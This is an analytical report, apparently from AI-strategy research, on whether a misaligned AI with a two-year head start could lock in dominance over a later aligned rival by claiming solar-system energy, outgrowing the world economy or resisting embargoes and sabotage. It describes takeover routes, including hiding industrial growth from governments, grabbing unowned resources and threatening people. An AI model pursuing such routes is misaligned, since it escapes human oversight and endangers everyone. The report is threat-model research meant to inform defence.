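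A challenger with human supporters could close this gap quickly. One existing dataset contains about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers, or about seven hours each. If a million people wore cameras for eight hours a day, they would record 730 million hours in about three months, and their work would probably be more varied than the robots'. But video does not capture touch or force, and nobody outside the incumbent's factories could film processes that exist only there. The challenger would need its own machines to learn about touch, force and those processes, so this part of the incumbent's lead would last until the challenger had built them.

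The incumbent would have a better view of the present until the challenger had enough sensors of its own. That could take months or longer if the challenger needed new satellites, but having missed two years of readings would not prevent it from seeing what was happening now.

In the two-year case, only the incumbent's private record of the past would remain an advantage indefinitely, unless somebody leaked it. The two missing years would soon matter little for most scientific purposes, but they could matter much more in a conflict, because the incumbent could search old recordings for things it didn't know were important when it made them. If it discovered a hidden laboratory, for example, it could search two years of images and delivery records to find out who had supplied the laboratory. The challenger could not do the same to the incumbent unless somebody else had been recording.

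## When a temporary physical lead becomes permanent

An incumbent whose lead in factories would disappear within a decade could still stay ahead permanently if it first used those factories to take longer-lasting assets, most obviously finite resources that nobody owns yet.

A temporary physical lead may become permanent if the incumbent can claim whatever will eventually limit growth, such as energy, before the challenger would catch up. How bad that is for the challenger depends on how much the incumbent can claim and whether it can hold on to it.

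### Claiming the Sun's energy

Davidson's Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Collecting all the Sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold, unless raw materials ran short. Davidson also mentions that a leader could seize the high seas and patents, but these are tiny by comparison.

Technology must level off eventually. Once a leader has nothing left to discover, its followers can copy its technology and catch up. But they can't use sunlight that the leader's panels already collect. A leader that claims a share of the solar system while it is ahead could therefore keep that share long after everyone else has the same technology.

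In the two-year case, an incumbent whose stock doubles every year has four times as much as the challenger. If both sides claim energy in proportion to their stock, the incumbent gets 80% and the challenger 20%. When both have the same technology and have built everything their energy allows, the incumbent still produces four times as much. If each had its own equal supply of energy, they would end up level.

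The split depends heavily on how fast the incumbent's stock doubled during its head start:

| Doubling time | Stock ratio after a two-year head start | Incumbent's share | Challenger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.4 | 59% | 41% |
| 2 years | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 year | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 6 months | 16 | 94% | 6% |
| 3 months | 256 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The incumbent's share can also depend on when the claiming happens. In the earlier example of saturating growth, each side's output doubles every year until it reaches 1,024 times its starting level. The incumbent would get 80% if the claiming happened at any time from year two to year ten, 67% in year eleven, and 50% in year twelve, when the challenger catches up.

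MacAskill, in *How to make the future better*, warns that one country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. He suggests we might want to delay large-scale extraction and settlement in space. In the example, a delay from year two to year ten would achieve nothing, but a delay to year twelve would make the shares equal. Somebody would also have to enforce the delay against the incumbent, which may be harder than catching up.

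Even 20% of the Sun's energy is at least 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A challenger that only wanted to keep people safe and comfortable would need far less. An 80–20 split is therefore a disaster mainly if the incumbent can use its larger share to take the rest.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. If so, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. That would protect the challenger's one-fifth share as well as the incumbent's four-fifths. But the same advantage might not apply to two rivals collecting energy from the same Sun, because they would be much closer together than star systems, which are light-years apart.

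### If the first to arrive takes everything

Davidson asks whether a country could seize more than 99% of the solar system's energy without already having more than 99% of the world's output. One might expect a country with 60% of output to get about 60% of the new resources, particularly if other countries realised that it would dominate them if it took everything. But the leader might convince them that it would respect their sovereignty, and going first might bring a large advantage. Davidson finds it plausible that one country would claim nearly everything, but leaves the question open. Leaving it open seems right, since nobody has ever competed for resources in this way.

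The lead an incumbent needs for dominance depends on whether claims are proportional to stock or the winner takes everything. An incumbent with 10% more stock than the challenger would get 52% if claims were proportional, a negligible advantage, but 100% if the winner took everything. A small lead could therefore create dominance in a winner-take-all contest, while proportional claiming can only preserve dominance that already exists.

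Jordan Stone argues for a large first-mover advantage in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. Stone imagines machines that mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material, and use the power to mine more. This growth starts slowly and speeds up so much that in one published plan for collecting the Sun's energy, 99% of the material arrives in the last four of 31 years. Stone estimates that near the end, the first mover would have about five times as much energy as its rival.

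Catching up also gets more expensive the longer a rival waits. By Stone's figures, the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If the first mover had started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to match it, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment. The challenger in this report is only two years late, so at a steady growth rate it would need about nine times the original investment, or $4.5 billion. A government could easily afford that, although it might still struggle with the launches.

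A first mover with five times its rival's energy would have 83% of the total. To get the rest, it would have to stop the rival from using its share. Stone suggests that the first mover could attack, or place its collectors closer to the Sun so that they shade the rival's. But the rival could move its collectors closer still, until the equipment overheated. The advantage might then go to whoever had the best design, and that could be an equally intelligent latecomer.

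An incumbent might also stop others from reaching space. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that armed satellites and interceptors could let a few states do this, much as the strongest navies once controlled sea trade routes. An incumbent with that power could take its time claiming the resources there.

Current law offers little protection. Stone argues that every step, from mining asteroids to collecting sunlight in orbit around the Sun, is already legal or has a precedent. Stricter rules might not help, because a misaligned incumbent could ignore them while the challenger obeyed.

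### Is two years enough?

Stone guesses that surrounding the Sun with collectors would take between 20 and 60 years. One commenter thinks it could be much faster, because machines that doubled every month could take the planet Mercury apart in about four years. Another doubts the whole idea, and compares the gap between today's research and a self-copying factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern gigafactory.

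Even if the commenter's machines doubled every month, they would have dismantled less than a millionth of Mercury after two years, so almost everything would still be unclaimed when the challenger arrived. But the incumbent would have about 17 million times as many machines as the challenger, so it would get almost everything that either claimed afterwards. Its lead in machines would therefore matter much more than the material it had already taken.

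A commenter also objects that nobody would let a rival start a year early, because every group with the technology would know that a one-year gap was decisive. The objection is reasonable for competing governments, but it doesn't apply to a challenger that starts late because it didn't exist yet.

Some early steps into space may come soon. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several large technology companies plan to run AI data centres in orbit, mainly because solar panels there can get stronger, steadier sunlight. The panels would collect a negligible part of the Sun's energy, but an incumbent that took over one of these companies would start with rockets and some experience of building in orbit.

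In a comment on Stone's essay, Davidson guesses that Earth has enough room for accelerating growth to produce a decisive advantage, so the contest could end before space matters.

During its first two years, the incumbent would probably do better to claim things on Earth, such as ore deposits, grid connections and several years of a chip maker's output. It could buy these, but most such claims last only as long as courts and governments respect them. A government that discovered a misaligned AI behind a mining company could cancel the company's licences, if the government still controlled the mine.

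### If intelligence levels off before industry does

A challenger has the best chance of catching up if AI stops improving while industry can still grow a lot. Davidson raised this possibility in the comments on Forethought's article. Suppose AI improves very quickly by rewriting its own software, then runs out of improvements to make. A country that started late, such as Germany, would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry kept growing for many more years, the country might have time to catch up in factories too.

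Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if events came in that order. The latecomers might catch up or nearly catch up, though they would be substantially worse off relative to the leader than when they started. But he expects the two kinds of growth to overlap. He thinks that by the time a country had made up a six-month delay in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world economy, weighting each part by how useful it is for further growth. The leader could then stop trading and outgrow everyone else.

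Kokotajlo gives the example of Israel developing superintelligence six months before the United States. He admits this is unlikely, since the United States has more than ten times the computing power and would probably catch up quickly. But if it did happen, he expects Israel would already be producing advanced robots and weapons while the United States was still converting its first factories.

Kokotajlo also returns to his 2019 argument about military technology. If progress is 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress, which would be a huge military advantage. His later retraction doesn't undermine this version, because the retraction was about whether a leader could keep its lead in time as progress sped up, and here he assumes the leader still has six months.

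Even Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the world would eventually catch up unless the leader used its advantage to conquer territory or claim resources in space.

Davidson accepted that a leader that had more than half of the world's useful capital within six months could outgrow everyone else. He was less confident that factories and machines could double in under three months so soon after AI levelled off. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the leader will have built by the time others have equally good AI, which in this report's scenario is the day the challenger arrives.

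### Could the incumbent outgrow the world in two years?

In Forethought's article, Davidson calculates how much physical capital a company could gain if it had the best AI to itself. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, assuming yearly output of $100 trillion and four dollars of capital per dollar of output. A company that spent $1 trillion a year could never buy most of that. But if it acquired $1 trillion of self-reproducing machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

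The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the machines doubled every two months, the company would have only $23 trillion after nine months, about 6% of what the rest of the world has. If they doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers, it would have $1.7 trillion.

An incumbent with a two-year head start has more time to grow, and the scenario gives it the best AI throughout. Starting with $1 trillion, it would need to double its capital about every 2.8 months to match the rest of the world's $400 trillion before the challenger arrived. Doubling yearly would give it $4 trillion, or 1% of that total. If it somehow started with a tenth of the world's capital, doubling about every seven and a half months would be enough.

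These figures probably make the incumbent look weaker than it would be, because most of the world's capital, such as roads and office buildings, can't make robots or more of itself. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion were useful for rapid growth, the incumbent would have to pass $40 trillion, and doubling every four and a half months would be enough.

The company would also have to avoid being stopped by governments. Davidson expects they would have very strong reasons to intervene, since so much industrial capacity could easily become military power. A company working in secret might avoid intervention for a while, but a hundredfold increase in its factories would be hard to hide.

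### The strategy-stealing assumption

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies a similar idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, people with similar resources and equally capable AI systems could use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that is useful for many goals, such as money or energy.

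Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could do whatever the AI did. The AI and the 99 groups would do equally well on average, so people would keep 99% of the influence.

This is reassuring when people start with nearly everything. In the two-year case, the incumbent has the larger share, so the same argument favours it. A challenger with 20% could expect to keep 20%, but without allies it couldn't increase its share just by being clever, because the incumbent is equally clever and can use the same ideas.

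The assumption is most doubtful when one side's move prevents the other from copying it. If the incumbent claims an asteroid, the challenger can claim another, but only while unclaimed ones remain.

The strategy-stealing argument may also fail in a war. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* points out that the argument applies to symmetric games, whereas in many conflicts one side prepares its defences and the other then chooses how to attack them. Even in a symmetric fight, the larger side may gain more than a proportional share. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula, this happens whenever *m*, which sets how strongly relative force affects the outcome, is above 1.

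Destruction may also be easier than defence. People need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, and an AI system doesn't, so a misaligned incumbent could make threats that the challenger couldn't usefully make in return. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* studies whether aligned AI could protect people from hostile AI, and concludes that the balance between attack and defence is still uncertain. People might therefore remain in danger even if somebody had solved technical alignment. If attack is easier, the incumbent's factories are in danger too, but a challenger that wants to protect people gains little from a war that also destroys what people need to survive.

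An aligned challenger would also accept limits that the incumbent ignored. It might refuse to deceive people or endanger bystanders, and might have to wait for permission. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do much worse than one that pursues their real goals with all its skill. Its users might not even understand the strategies they needed to copy.

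Christiano replied that people needn't give such narrow instructions. They could ask the AI to gain flexible influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it, while leaving the methods to the AI. That would help speed up decisions, but the AI would still have to avoid methods that its users would reject if they understood them. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

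Looking after people could also limit the challenger's growth. If the challenger spent half of its output on people and the incumbent reinvested everything, Binder's doubling times imply that the incumbent's lead would grow from 4:1 to 16:1 in five years. However, people's basic needs don't double every year. If the challenger spent a fixed amount on them, that amount would soon be a tiny fraction of its output, so the challenger would suffer a one-time setback instead of continuing to fall further behind.

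### Allies

The 4 to 1 ratio assumes the challenger starts with as much capital as the incumbent did. A challenger with allies could start with much more. If it began with four times the incumbent's original capital, the two would be level on the day it arrived. With eight times as much, the challenger would be ahead by 2 to 1 and would get two-thirds of any resources they claimed in proportion to their capital.

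An incumbent that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every year would have $4 trillion when the challenger arrived two years later. The owners of 1% of the world's capital could match that, although they would need time to convert their factories. If the incumbent had doubled its capital every three months, it would have $256 trillion, and the challenger would need the support of most of the world.

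Refusing to trade with the incumbent could also help. Kokotajlo's claim that a small country could outgrow the world assumes that nobody attacks it or imposes a very strict embargo, and he isn't sure an embargo would work. Its success depends on whether the incumbent can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output by a factor of three, because no country makes every essential product. An incumbent cut off by everyone might suffer at least as much, while its opponents could still trade with one another.

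Such a coalition may be hard to hold together. Davidson describes a world of 100 people with equal wealth, in which 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Members of a coalition against the incumbent might similarly worry about what the challenger's owners would do to them after a victory.

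Davidson suggests that a shared ideology, or binding promises that members make using AI, could hold a bloc together. The danger from the incumbent might also unite them, at least until the incumbent was defeated. But the incumbent could offer some members very good deals to leave, so governments would probably have to enforce the embargo.

### Factories can't hide

Factories and power stations are fixed in place, and rivals can often see them from above. An incumbent that relies more on its physical lead has more such sites to protect.

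Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to exploit vulnerabilities of this general kind. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Such deterrence can work only if rivals notice in time, and a misaligned AI might not look like a bid for dominance until it was too late. It might also care less than a government about the threat of retaliation.

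How much damage to its factories would set the incumbent back depends on how quickly it could rebuild. If its stock doubles every *d* years and it loses a fraction *f* of it, the setback is

*d* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

If the incumbent's stock doubles every year, losing half of it would set the incumbent back a year, and losing three-quarters would erase its whole two-year lead. If the stock doubles every month, losing three-quarters would set it back only two months. Fixed plant is therefore a serious weakness for a slowly growing incumbent, but a much smaller one once machines can replace themselves quickly. The setback could be longer if the incumbent lost something it couldn't make itself, such as advanced chip-making equipment, and nobody would sell it a replacement.

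Destroying factories wouldn't necessarily remove the incumbent, which could have copies of itself elsewhere. The challenger's factories would be just as easy to find, and its supporters would also have to protect the cities that depend on the same power stations.
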